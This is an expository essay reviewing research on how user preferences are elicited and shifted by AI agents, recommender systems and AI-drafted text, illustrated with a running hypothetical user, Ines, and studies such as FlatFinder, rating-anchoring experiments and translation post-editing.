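One remedy for incomplete requests is to get the missing details before the work starts. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) compared this with telling the agent what it got wrong. Their agents used a desktop computer to complete tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and attempted each task three times.

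One task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using his Google Scholar profile. The researchers used a language model to write clarified instructions from the script that checks the result. The clarified version of this task listed the six columns to fill in and specified which of the profile's citation counts to use. In another condition, the agent started from the original instruction, and after each failure a language model simulating a user explained what was wrong in two to four sentences. In a third condition, the agent was told only that its attempt had failed. Agents in both feedback conditions could retry up to five times.

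| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified beforehand | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Specific feedback worked best for all three models, which newer versions have since replaced. The comparison with clarification is uneven because the agents with clarified instructions got no retries, and for Kimi, retrying alone helped more than clarification did. Comparing the two retry conditions is fairer, and there the content of the feedback added between 4 and 14 percentage points. To isolate the effect of timing, the study would also have needed to let some agents with clarified instructions retry.

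Feedback probably helps even when users know exactly what they want. Someone writing instructions in advance has to guess which of many possible misunderstandings will occur, whereas after a failed run they only need to address the one that did.

But the simulated user had a fixed goal. It drew on information from the checking script, which stayed the same throughout, so nothing the agent produced could change what counted as success. The experiment shows that feedback can supply information the instruction left out. It does not show whether a person would have learned from the failed attempt or settled for it. Ines's refusal to land after midnight resembles these tasks, but her 90-minute connection does not, because she had no view on connections to convey.

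### Benchmarks with changing requirements

Other recent benchmarks deliver requirements gradually, which is closer to how people work. Most still decide in advance where the conversation will end.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the distinction missing from the session logs. *Evolution feedback* adds or clarifies a requirement, while *completion feedback* reports that the agent has not met an existing one. Someone building a drawing program gives evolution feedback by asking for connecting lines that reroute when the user drags a shape, and completion feedback by saying afterwards that a line stayed where it was.

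In a test of 12 models on 61 tasks, the models completed 40.3% when they got all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. The final requirements were identical, so the models did better when they could work on a few at a time. Staged requests also gave them more turns, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

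Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found the opposite. They turned single requests into conversations where the user reveals, revises and sometimes redirects the task, and performance dropped substantially across model families. One likely reason for the disagreement is that requirements only accumulate in Feng and colleagues' tasks, whereas the simulated users in Tack and colleagues' study sometimes withdrew earlier ones.

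Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give some support to this explanation in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They found that requirements the user has replaced can still influence the agent's answer. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as they added more outdated information to the dialogues. On another set of tasks, keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467.

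A list like that would have worked well when Ines asked for a longer connection, but it could cause a problem with the hotel. It would replace her €120 limit with €170, which correctly records her latest instruction. But if she raised the limit only because the assistant had searched badly, the update would remove the only sign that she had wanted to pay less. If the assistant then searched more widely, it would have no reason to look for hotels below €120.

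These benchmarks cannot test for this, because their simulated users do not learn. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent can question a simulated client before building anything. The client already has the complete requirements, and another model checks its replies for accuracy. Few real clients could supply such complete requirements or such accurate replies. The simulated users in *SWE-WhatIf* are based on real sessions and react to what a new agent does, but they ask only for what the original person asked for. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different agent's work might have led the real person to a new request.

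### Learning the system's words

People also change how they ask. When two people keep talking about the same thing, they usually settle on the same name for it, which psychologists call *lexical entrainment*. Susan Brennan reported in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (1996) that people also do this with computers and adopt the computer's word in place of their own. This is often harmless, since someone who starts saying "directory" because the software does still means a folder.

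People who use code generators have to adjust more than single words, because only some ways of phrasing a request work. Beginners have to find out how detailed to be and which operations to name. In *"What It Wants Me To Say"*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) studied people who analyzed spreadsheet data by typing requests that a language model turned into code. The researchers' tool translated the code back into plain language, so that users could see a phrasing that worked and edit it. In a study with 24 people, this helped users understand what the system could do and how to talk to it better than general advice on phrasing did. This result doesn't show whether their reworded requests still covered everything they wanted.

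Suppose some people on Ines's badge list have registered twice. She asks the assistant to remove the duplicates, but it looks for identical rows, finds none and deletes nothing. She then tries "delete rows where the email address repeats", which removes fourteen rows, and she phrases the request that way from then on. If everyone had registered with a single address of their own, she would have learned a more precise way to say what she meant. But João Pedro Lima registered once with his work address and once with his private one, so he still gets two badges, and two colleagues who share an office address get only one between them.

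Her request was about people and is now about rows. She might knowingly accept that change if it only produces a spare badge, which costs almost nothing, but she is less likely to accept it if someone's badge is missing. The cases to show her are those where the two phrasings give different results. If she still wants the result that the old phrasing called for, the new one has dropped part of her request. If she is happy with either, or can explain from the purpose of the badges why the new result is better, she hasn't lost anything. Translating the code back into plain language could help her spot the problem, because the translation would mention email addresses. But she might just recognize the request she had typed and move on.

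In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to AI agents use two commercial ones for jobs such as planning a three-day holiday. The participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but their ideas of what the agents could do were often wrong. When a request fails, such beginners cannot easily tell whether they phrased it badly or asked for something impossible. They may give up on something the agent could have done if they had asked differently.

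Developers sometimes go further and let the assistant write the requirements. In the editor chats that Tang and colleagues analyzed for *Programming by Chat*, 6.9% of messages asked for written documents, often plans or lists of requirements for the assistant to follow later. The researchers warn that the assistant writes these documents from incomplete requests, so developers have to check both that the document says what they meant and that the code follows it. A developer who skims the requirements and replies "implement this" adopts all of them, including any that the assistant made up to fill a gap, and in later sessions those will look like the developer's own.

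## What recommender systems show about critiques and displayed ratings

When a developer approves requirements that an assistant wrote, it is hard to find out later which ones the developer already had in mind. This sort of question is easier to study with recommender systems, which suggest films, products or places to live. Someone who has picked an apartment can read the full list of vacancies and say whether a different one would have been better. Experiments of this kind have mostly found that reacting to examples helps people work out what they want. Researchers can also change a predicted film rating at random and see whether people's own ratings move with it. They have mostly found that people's ratings drift toward the displayed number.

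### Seven places to live

In *example critiquing*, people state preferences by saying what is wrong with the options they see. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) explain the method in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* through the example of a student choosing among seven places.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
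| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| C | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| D | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| E | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| F | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| G | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

At first she mentions only that she wants a low rent, though she would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university. The cheapest option meets neither of these other wishes, and her best compromise is D, the unfurnished studio five minutes away.

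Some critiquing tools keep no record of what the user said earlier. Among the options that fix the latest complaint, they pick the one most similar to the option on the screen. Such a tool starts with A, and the student objects that it is furnished. The tool offers C, the most similar unfurnished place. She says C is too far away, so it offers G, another unfurnished apartment, seven minutes from the university. She says G is too expensive, and the tool goes back to C. She can keep going back and forth between C and G without ever seeing D.

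Part of the trouble is that D is a studio, and the student never asked for an apartment. The tool searches for places that resemble C in every respect she hasn't criticised, so it treats her silence about the type of housing as approval. Ines had the same problem with her badges when she overlooked "J. Lima".

A tool that stores critiques avoids the loop. After her first critique, it looks for a cheap, unfurnished place, and C and D are equally good. Suppose it shows C. When she says that C is too far away, it looks for somewhere cheap, unfurnished and close, and D beats G by 200 francs. She makes the same first two critiques as before but doesn't need the third.

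Viappiani and colleagues store critiques as *soft constraints*, which give an option a penalty for breaking a wish instead of ruling it out. In one of their examples, someone wants at least 30 square metres but could live with slightly less. The penalty for an area of $x$ square metres is

$$\text{penalty}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x < 25 \\ 0.2\,(30 - x) & \text{if } 25 \le x \le 30 \\ 0 & \text{if } x > 30 \end{cases}$$

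A 28-square-metre place gets a penalty of 0.4, which a low rent could offset when the tool adds up the penalties for all her wishes.

This could have helped with Ines's hotel. If the specification had kept her €120 limit as a soft constraint instead of replacing it, the €165 room would have counted as a tolerable breach, and any €115 room the assistant found later would have gone to the top of the list.

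### Means objectives

The tool could also ask the student what she wants. Suppose a form first asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind, but she wants an unfurnished place and thinks apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she ticks "apartment". Her answer is a *means objective*, a preference that someone states in place of their real aim because they believe the two go together. Viappiani and colleagues take the term from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney.

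Her belief is correct. All three apartments in the table are unfurnished, compared with one of the two studios and neither of the rooms. But her answer counts against D and makes C or even G look like the best choice.

Forms lead to such answers because the questions and their order are fixed before the user knows how the options vary. If the form has no question about furniture, or that question comes later, she has to express the wish in her answer to the current one. Viappiani and colleagues also mention shoppers who cannot ask for quality directly, so they ask for a manufacturer with a good reputation.

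This can still happen when people type requests in their own words. Ines asked the assistant to delete rows with repeated email addresses when her goal was to give each person one badge. Her wish for a hotel within walking distance may also have been a means objective. If she only wanted to be sure of reaching the meeting on time, a hotel beside a tram stop might do as well, and she gave up very little by accepting one. If she was looking forward to the walk, her change was an accommodation. The assistant could have asked her why she wanted to walk.

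The same researchers' *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (2006) compared an ordinary form with two versions of a critiquing tool. Critiquing achieved almost three times the decision accuracy for only slightly more effort. Decision accuracy is the share of people whose choice with the tool matches the one they make after reviewing all the options. Critiquing also differs from a form in showing examples and letting people revise as they go, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding means objectives. Still, the difference is large and counts against starting with a fixed questionnaire.

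### Examples that prompt new wishes

People's critiques depend on which options they see. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life might be shown only laptops that weigh about three kilograms, and she may never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues treat this as anchoring, since she compares each laptop with the heavy ones around it. She could end the search satisfied, with every stated preference met, and still have missed the laptop she would have liked best.

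They propose adding *suggestions*, options that are not the best match for what the person has said so far but might become the best if she stated one more preference. Choosing options for variety alone is a poor way to find suggestions. In the housing example, E differs from A in every column, so a tool that selected for the greatest contrast would show it. But C is also an unfurnished apartment, and it is cheaper and nearer than E. Even if the student wanted to live 32 minutes away, B would be cheaper. She would therefore learn little from E about what she could get.

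D is a much better suggestion. It costs more than A and B, but it would be worth considering if she wanted a studio, an unfurnished place or a shorter journey. To estimate how likely that is, the researchers assume a 50% chance that she has a preference about each attribute she hasn't mentioned. If she cares about the type, they give a studio a 50% chance of being what she wants, and they do the same for unfurnished places. For distance, D is 12 minutes nearer than A, out of a range of 30 minutes, and they halve the result because she might prefer to live farther away. That makes 20%. The chance that at least one of these preferences would favour D is

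$$1 - (1 - 0.5 \times 0.5)(1 - 0.5 \times 0.2)(1 - 0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 0.49$$

The same calculation gives 0.45 for C, about 0.13 for B, 0.03 for F and zero for E and G. So the tool would suggest D first, even though the student has told it nothing about furniture or distance.

In one set of simulations, this method brought out up to 73% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 5% for examples chosen mainly for variety. But the simulated users had a complete set of preferences from the start and only had to reveal them. Real people might not form a preference until they saw the example, or might ignore the example.

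Viappiani and colleagues therefore put a search tool, FlatFinder, online for students looking for housing in the winter of 2004–2005. One version showed six best matches, and the other showed three best matches and three suggestions. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences, while the others added 0.64. The two groups started with similar numbers of preferences and went through about three rounds of critiquing each, so longer searching does not explain the difference. More preferences are not necessarily better ones, though, since the dietitian who began asking for bulleted lists had also added a requirement.

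A supervised study measured accuracy with 40 volunteers, mostly undergraduates. Each used both versions of the tool, then looked through all 100 apartments in the database and said which was truly best.

| Order of the tools | Accuracy after the first | Accuracy after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The first column gives the fairest comparison because neither group had searched before. The 80% comes from students who had used both tools. They had already seen apartments and worked out some of their wishes with the first version, and they were supposed to change their choice only if they found something better with the second. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 78%" is the rise from 45% to 80%. Comparing only the tools each group used first gives an improvement of 60%.

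Searching twice did not help the other group, so the suggestions seem to have mattered, although that group also had less room to improve. With about 20 students in each group, the difference between 45% and 72% is only five or six people.

New preferences probably explain some of the benefit of suggestions. Among students who missed their best apartment with the first tool, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it with the second, compared with 45% of the rest. A test of whether the number of preferences fully explained the effect of suggestions was inconclusive. Viappiani and colleagues think suggestions may also lead people to state better preferences.

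The rents in this study look much like Ines's hotel prices. Students who used the version with suggestions second switched from apartments averaging 587 francs to ones averaging 613. The researchers think these students discovered features worth paying for, but also that having already settled for a fairly high rent made them readier to accept a higher one, which sounds more like anchoring. Most of them still preferred their new choice after reading the full list, which supports discovery. But they had used both tools by then, so their preference doesn't show what they would have wanted without either.

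### Ratings that move toward the display

Many film sites predict how many stars a user would give a film, show the prediction, and later ask for the user's own rating. The user could give the predicted rating as their answer, whereas a suggested apartment gives someone more to think about.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People were highly consistent when the screen showed no prediction. When it showed a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move toward it. Users could still detect systems that manipulated predictions.

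But these people were rating films from memory. Someone who has half forgotten a film might reasonably be guided by a system that has usually been right about their taste.

For *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked people to rate things immediately after watching or reading them for the study. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Beforehand, some read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5, while others read 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The episode's average rating was 3.48 stars among people who saw the high number, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 in a control group that saw no prediction. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect by the usual convention.

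Among people who saw the prediction only after watching the episode, average ratings still differed, at 3.43 and 2.88. The timing of the prediction had no detectable effect, so it seems to influence people mostly when they turn their impressions into a number of stars, rather than by changing how much they enjoy the episode.

The source of the number also seemed to matter. Among people who read that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people partly treat a prediction as advice, which they would be unlikely to do with an arbitrary number such as the last digits of their Social Security number. With about 30 people in each group, it is hard to say how much a system's apparent reliability changes the effect.

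The second experiment used real predictions. A recommender system learned from each person's ratings of familiar television shows and chose one they had not seen. Of the 197 people, some saw its true prediction, some saw the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. They were not all watching the same show, so the researchers measured *rating drift*:

$$\text{rating drift} = \text{user's rating} - \text{system's unaltered prediction}$$

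Drift averaged +0.40 with the raised predictions and −0.12 with the lowered ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The evidence of anchoring is this difference rather than the drift itself, which averaged +0.14 even among people who saw no prediction, because the system had guessed a little low. Showing the true prediction barely changed the drift, which averaged +0.13.

The third experiment tested smaller changes. Sixty-one people rated 50 jokes so that a recommender system could learn their taste, then rated 40 more with predicted ratings beside them. The researchers left ten of those predictions unaltered and moved the other 30 up or down by 0.5 to 1.5 stars.

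| Change to the displayed prediction | Average rating drift |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added to or removed from the prediction. The relationship was roughly linear, so a prediction doesn't have to be far off to have an effect. The researchers also calculated, for each person, the correlation between the change in the displayed prediction and the drift in the rating. It averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the display closely while others ignored it or moved the opposite way.

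### How a pulled rating confirms the prediction

Recommender systems learn from ratings, including the ones they have influenced. Suppose Ines would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If seeing it moves her rating 0.35 of the way toward 4, in line with the average for the jokes, she gives the film 3.35 stars, ignoring rounding.

| | Ines sees no prediction | Ines sees a prediction of 4 |
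|---|---|---|
| Her rating | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| Error that the developer measures | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Next prediction for a similar film, if the system corrects half the error | 3.50 | 3.68 |

Displaying the prediction has reduced the system's measured error by about a third, even though the system is no better at predicting what Ines likes. A developer who used her rating to check the system would take the smaller error as partial confirmation that the prediction was right.

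If her opinion of such films stays at 3 stars, the system's predictions will still reach 3, but more slowly. The prediction of 3.68 leads her to rate the next film about 3.24, which lowers the system's prediction again. But if she starts to think of herself as someone who quite likes these films, the predictions may settle above 3, and the system's records would not show that it had ever been wrong.

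The effects can also spread to other users. Many systems use *collaborative filtering*, which recommends things liked by people with similar ratings. Suppose Marta would give a film 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4.5, while Bruno would give it 4 but sees 2.5. With the same pull as before, her rating rises to 3.53 and his falls to 3.48. On a site that uses half stars, both would enter 3.5. Their own opinions differ by a full star, but the system would count the matching ratings as evidence that they have the same taste. Cosley and colleagues were already concerned that influenced opinions might be less useful for recommending things to others.

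*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm for removing the pull of displayed ratings after users had submitted their own. It found this very problematic, most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. A formula that lowered Marta's 3.5 to roughly 3 would also lower the rating of someone who had ignored the display and really meant 3.5.

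### Changing the display and asking first

Collecting a rating that doesn't need correcting would be better. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested different ways of displaying predictions and found that graphical designs reduced the bias more than numerical ones. One cause they identified is *scale compatibility*, meaning that the prediction and the answer use the same scale, so a person can repeat a prediction in stars as an answer in stars without converting it. This was not the only cause, which may be why none of the designs removed the bias entirely.

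Leaving out the predicted rating may work better. A *top-N list* names the items a system recommends most highly. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Effects of personalized and aggregate top-N recommendation lists on user preference ratings* (2021), the same group found that such lists did not bias later ratings the way displayed predictions do.

Recommendations can influence people before they rate anything. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which recommendations changed what users believed about films. Those beliefs predicted what they would watch. A site could therefore collect honest ratings of films it had steered people toward. Some companies may not mind, since shifting preferences can be profitable. Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* warns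 that manipulated systems could lead customers to pay more.

Another approach is to ask people to predict their own ratings. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared 551 of these guesses with ratings the members entered at least a day later. The guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained on the site's data. Adding the guesses to all the machine predictions reduced the mean squared error by 26%.

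These results count against the idea that people make up an opinion only when a rating box appears. The members may not have had finished preferences, but they evidently knew something about their own taste that the site did not. A guess may itself have become an anchor, so that someone who had predicted 4 stars later felt inclined to give 4. Chen and colleagues checked this using films that members had rated years earlier but now reported as unseen. The new guesses correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which they could not have influenced.

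The guesses were less useful for ranking a member's own films. Given two films that a member later rated differently, the guesses ranked them correctly 72% of the time. The trained recommenders did so 64% to 67% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better. Members also left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and most of the films they guessed about never got a usable later rating. People tend to watch films they expect to enjoy, so the 551 are not a random sample either.

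Asking first also works only if the person already has a preference. Before showing Ines any flights, the assistant could have asked how long she wanted between connecting flights. The 35-minute connection in Frankfurt would not have influenced her answer. But she had never thought about connections, so she might well have said that she didn't mind.

### Why examples and scores had different effects

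A student who sees the studio at D and asks for somewhere unfurnished has to decide which of its features matter to her. The tool has shown her that such a place exists, but it hasn't suggested a response. Someone who sees "4.5 stars" and has to reply in stars, however, can adopt that rating with very little thought. This fits the evidence that people follow a prediction less when it is shown graphically.

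The number of points of comparison also matters. Three suggestions that differ in rent, distance and furniture are harder to treat as a single standard than one predicted rating. Examples lose this advantage when they are all alike, so the shopper looking at a page of three-kilogram laptops is not much better off than someone looking at a single number.

The examples also contained facts. A student who learns that she can have an unfurnished studio five minutes away for 600 francs has a good reason to revise her wishes, but the made-up predictions of 1.5 and 4.5 contained no information about the sitcom. Real predictions are usually somewhat informative, so an unsure viewer can reasonably follow one. But the system asks for a rating to get new information about the viewer, and if the viewer defers to the prediction, it mostly gets its own estimate back.

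Some of the contrast may also come from the studies' methods. In the housing experiments, researchers counted new preferences and checked final choices, but they did not randomly vary the apartments' details. They could easily have missed any effect of the displayed apartments on the limits that FlatFinder users stated, such as "price less than 600 francs". A student might discover from the suggestions that she wants to live near the university, then set a limit of ten minutes because the places she has just seen are eight or nine minutes away.

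People in the rating experiments could not give reasons for their ratings, which a critique at least allows. If a low predicted rating made someone notice that a joke was stale, they could only give it fewer stars, and the researchers would have recorded this as drift.

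## Why edited drafts stay close to the assistant's version

People often change little of what an assistant writes for them, and the parts they leave alone are hard to interpret. This limits what a developer can learn from edits, which should in principle show much more than ratings do about what people want, because someone who dislikes a draft can rewrite every word of it.

Suppose Ines needs a farewell message for Rui, who is leaving the company after eleven years. On her own, she would have written four lines, with a joke about the printer that only he could fix. The assistant writes three paragraphs thanking him, on behalf of the whole team, for his "unwavering dedication". She changes that phrase to "patience", adds the printer joke and sends the message.

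A woman who edited only part of an assistant's farewell message to a colleague may have left the rest because changing it was too much *effort*. People tend to stop editing when the next change seems more trouble than it is worth. She may have *failed to notice* that the message speaks for the whole team, when she meant to thank him herself. The draft may be a *real improvement* because it mentions the new staff he trained, which she would have been sorry to leave out. Or her *preference may have changed*, so that after reading three solemn paragraphs she now thinks a farewell should sound solemn.

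Rui gets the same message in every case, so telling the explanations apart takes a further test.

| Explanation | What Ines would do if it were true |
|---|---|
| Effort | Send her own four lines if someone handed them to her already written |
| Failure to notice | Change "the whole team" once someone pointed it out |
| Real improvement | Keep the draft, for reasons she would have accepted before seeing it |
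| Changed preference | Keep the draft, for reasons she would not have accepted before, and perhaps write the next message that way unaided |

More than one can be true of the same message.

### Choosing between two finished paragraphs

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,501 British adults for their main study and gave each three political propositions, on subjects such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the list or the finished paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would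 rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of the 4,503 cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

Effort can't explain that choice, because both paragraphs were already finished, but it may explain why people edited so little. The participants were paid volunteers writing to nobody in particular, and the researchers acknowledge that people might edit more when the stakes are higher.

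In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The model may have found better words for a view they already held, which is plausible given how much trouble people have describing their preferences. Or the AI's paragraph may have shifted their view slightly. The writers' reasons can't show which happened, because people sometimes explain a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

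For one of each writer's three propositions, the model received only the writer's agreement rating, so it had to make up all the reasons. Writers still edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs and preferred more than half of them to their own. Some presumably read a good argument they hadn't thought of and agreed with it, which could count as a discovery. Others may have kept an argument because it supported their position. The researchers asked writers how much they agreed only before showing them the AI paragraph, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

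### Was the AI version better?

About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them and rated how the text and its writer came across. The writers had also said how acceptable they would find various changes in these impressions.

| With AI, the text or its writer seemed | Change on a 100-point scale | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
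| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions or background came across, but it made them seem more hopeful, less angry and better educated.

Whether AI help improves a paragraph depends on the paragraph's purpose. When AI had helped, readers' impressions of the writers matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely, so the drafts were worse for writers who wanted to be understood accurately. But the drafts were better for persuasion. In a later experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. This advantage came from the paragraphs that had distorted readers' impressions most, and the least distorting ones had no detectable advantage. Someone who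 only wanted to win an argument could sensibly choose the AI version even after learning about the distortion.

To find out whether writers didn't know about the distortions, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. One version said AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred.

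The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation. That seems right for the general risk, but the warning didn't identify which words in each writer's paragraph were the problem. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph and find nothing wrong. In a stronger test, the researchers would tell writers that readers had placed their paragraph at 85 out of 100 while they had placed themselves at 70, and highlight the sentence responsible.

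There is better evidence that writers accept the distortion as a tradeoff. In another experiment, software generated several paragraphs and picked the one it predicted would be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but writers strictly preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI drafts did. Writers apparently liked qualities that tend to come with sounding extreme. This fits the explanation that writers keep the AI's version because it is better, at least by their own standards, though they would have preferred it without the added extremity.

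### Sounding like oneself

People may care less about their own wording in a paragraph on vaccination policy than in a wedding vow. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where personal style matters, including vows and letters of apology. The 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from an OpenAI model and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. The researchers compared the texts using software that learns an author's style from examples of who wrote what.

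Participants' edits moved the drafts toward their own styles more than toward other participants' styles, so they were not just making the text sound generally human. They changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". One replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Yet the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' unassisted writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than their own editors' unassisted writing.

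Participants nevertheless rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the ones they had written themselves. They may have missed the remaining traces of the model. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people look for well-known signs, such as em dashes and the word "delve", and overlook the rest. Or the software may have measured features that people don't consider part of their style, in which case they missed nothing that mattered to them. Its scores correlated only weakly with participants' own ratings (0.24).

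Effort probably played some part, since participants found writing alone somewhat more demanding than editing. But those who wanted to write alone in future cared no more than the others about the trouble of fixing the style, and more about the drafts' lack of originality. Nobody tested whether the drafts made better vows, which would have required an audience.

The only change in preference the experiment recorded was about the writing method. Participants became more willing to use AI for personal writing, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft next time. To learn whether their taste in prose had also changed, the researchers would need to compare what people wrote alone before and after editing the drafts. The existing comparison may also exaggerate the gap because the unassisted texts came from different tasks, and a person may write an apology in a different style from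 their vows.

### Noticing a problem and leaving it in

People sometimes hand in text that they know doesn't sound like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model. Those who used it heavily were more likely to say the essay was less creative and not in their voice. They had noticed the difference, so they must have kept the text for another reason, which could easily be the effort of rewriting it.

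Essays that took no side were also almost 70% more common among participants who used the model heavily. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write the essay. In Röttger's study, by contrast, the models made people seem more extreme, perhaps because the models always had the writer's position to work from.

The same researchers gave language models essays that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A grammar edit removed "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. People who ask for grammar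 corrections have little reason to check whether the edit changed their conclusion.

Missed problems are easier to identify when the draft describes something other people can check. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 beginners to write narration of videos for blind and low-vision audiences, both from scratch and by editing AI drafts. Weaker drafts led to more deletion and major rewriting, so the editors were willing to work harder when they could see the need. But they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies, and the existing wording could anchor their later edits. A wrong description of the screen stays wrong even if the editor's preferences change or the prose improves, so these errors must have survived because the editors overlooked them or didn't think them worth fixing.

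### Translators and the old system's wording

Companies that use machine translation can collect far more edits than any of these experiments, though the records may show only the text before and after. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied 24,220 pieces of text that an older system at Amazon had translated from English into Hindi and human editors had then corrected. They compared the corrected versions with the old system's output and with translations by a newer, stronger model. Their measure was the translation edit rate, or TER:

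$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn a machine translation into the human-edited version}}{\text{words in the human-edited version}}$$

The average was 0.426 for the old system and 0.517 for the newer model. The human version was closer to the old system's output in 55.3% of cases, closer to the newer model's in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest.

This causes problems when developers score a new model against human-edited translations. The researchers trained the newer model in several ways. One version imitated the human edits, and another used their own method, StalePO, which treats the edits as evidence of mistakes to avoid rather than as text to reproduce.

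| Version of the newer model | Change in share of texts passing all quality checks | Edits per 100 words to match the human version |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 51.6 |
| Trained to imitate the edits | +1.8 points | 50.2 |
| Trained with StalePO | +14.9 points | 53.5 |

Of the three versions, the one with by far the largest gain in quality scored worst for matching the human translations. Another language model judged quality, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller set. Part of the mismatch comes from vocabulary. Amazon's style guide calls for the conversational *entar*, borrowed from the English "enter", while the human-edited versions use the more formal *darj*.

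The editors' versions would be closer to the old system's output even if their preferences had never changed, so this closeness doesn't show that they came to prefer its formal Hindi. Suppose the old system translates a ten-word sentence and gets two words wrong. An editor whose tastes haven't changed replaces those two words and leaves the other eight because they need no correction, giving a TER of 0.2. The newer model produces an equally good translation that differs from the edited version in four words, so its TER is 0.4.

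Dhaipule and colleagues couldn't show that the old system had influenced the editors, because they had no translations that the same people had made from scratch. An editor who also writes *darj* when working alone didn't get the word from the machine. The researchers had also kept only Hindi edits that modernized the style or tidied the punctuation, so the distances may not be typical of all the editors' work.

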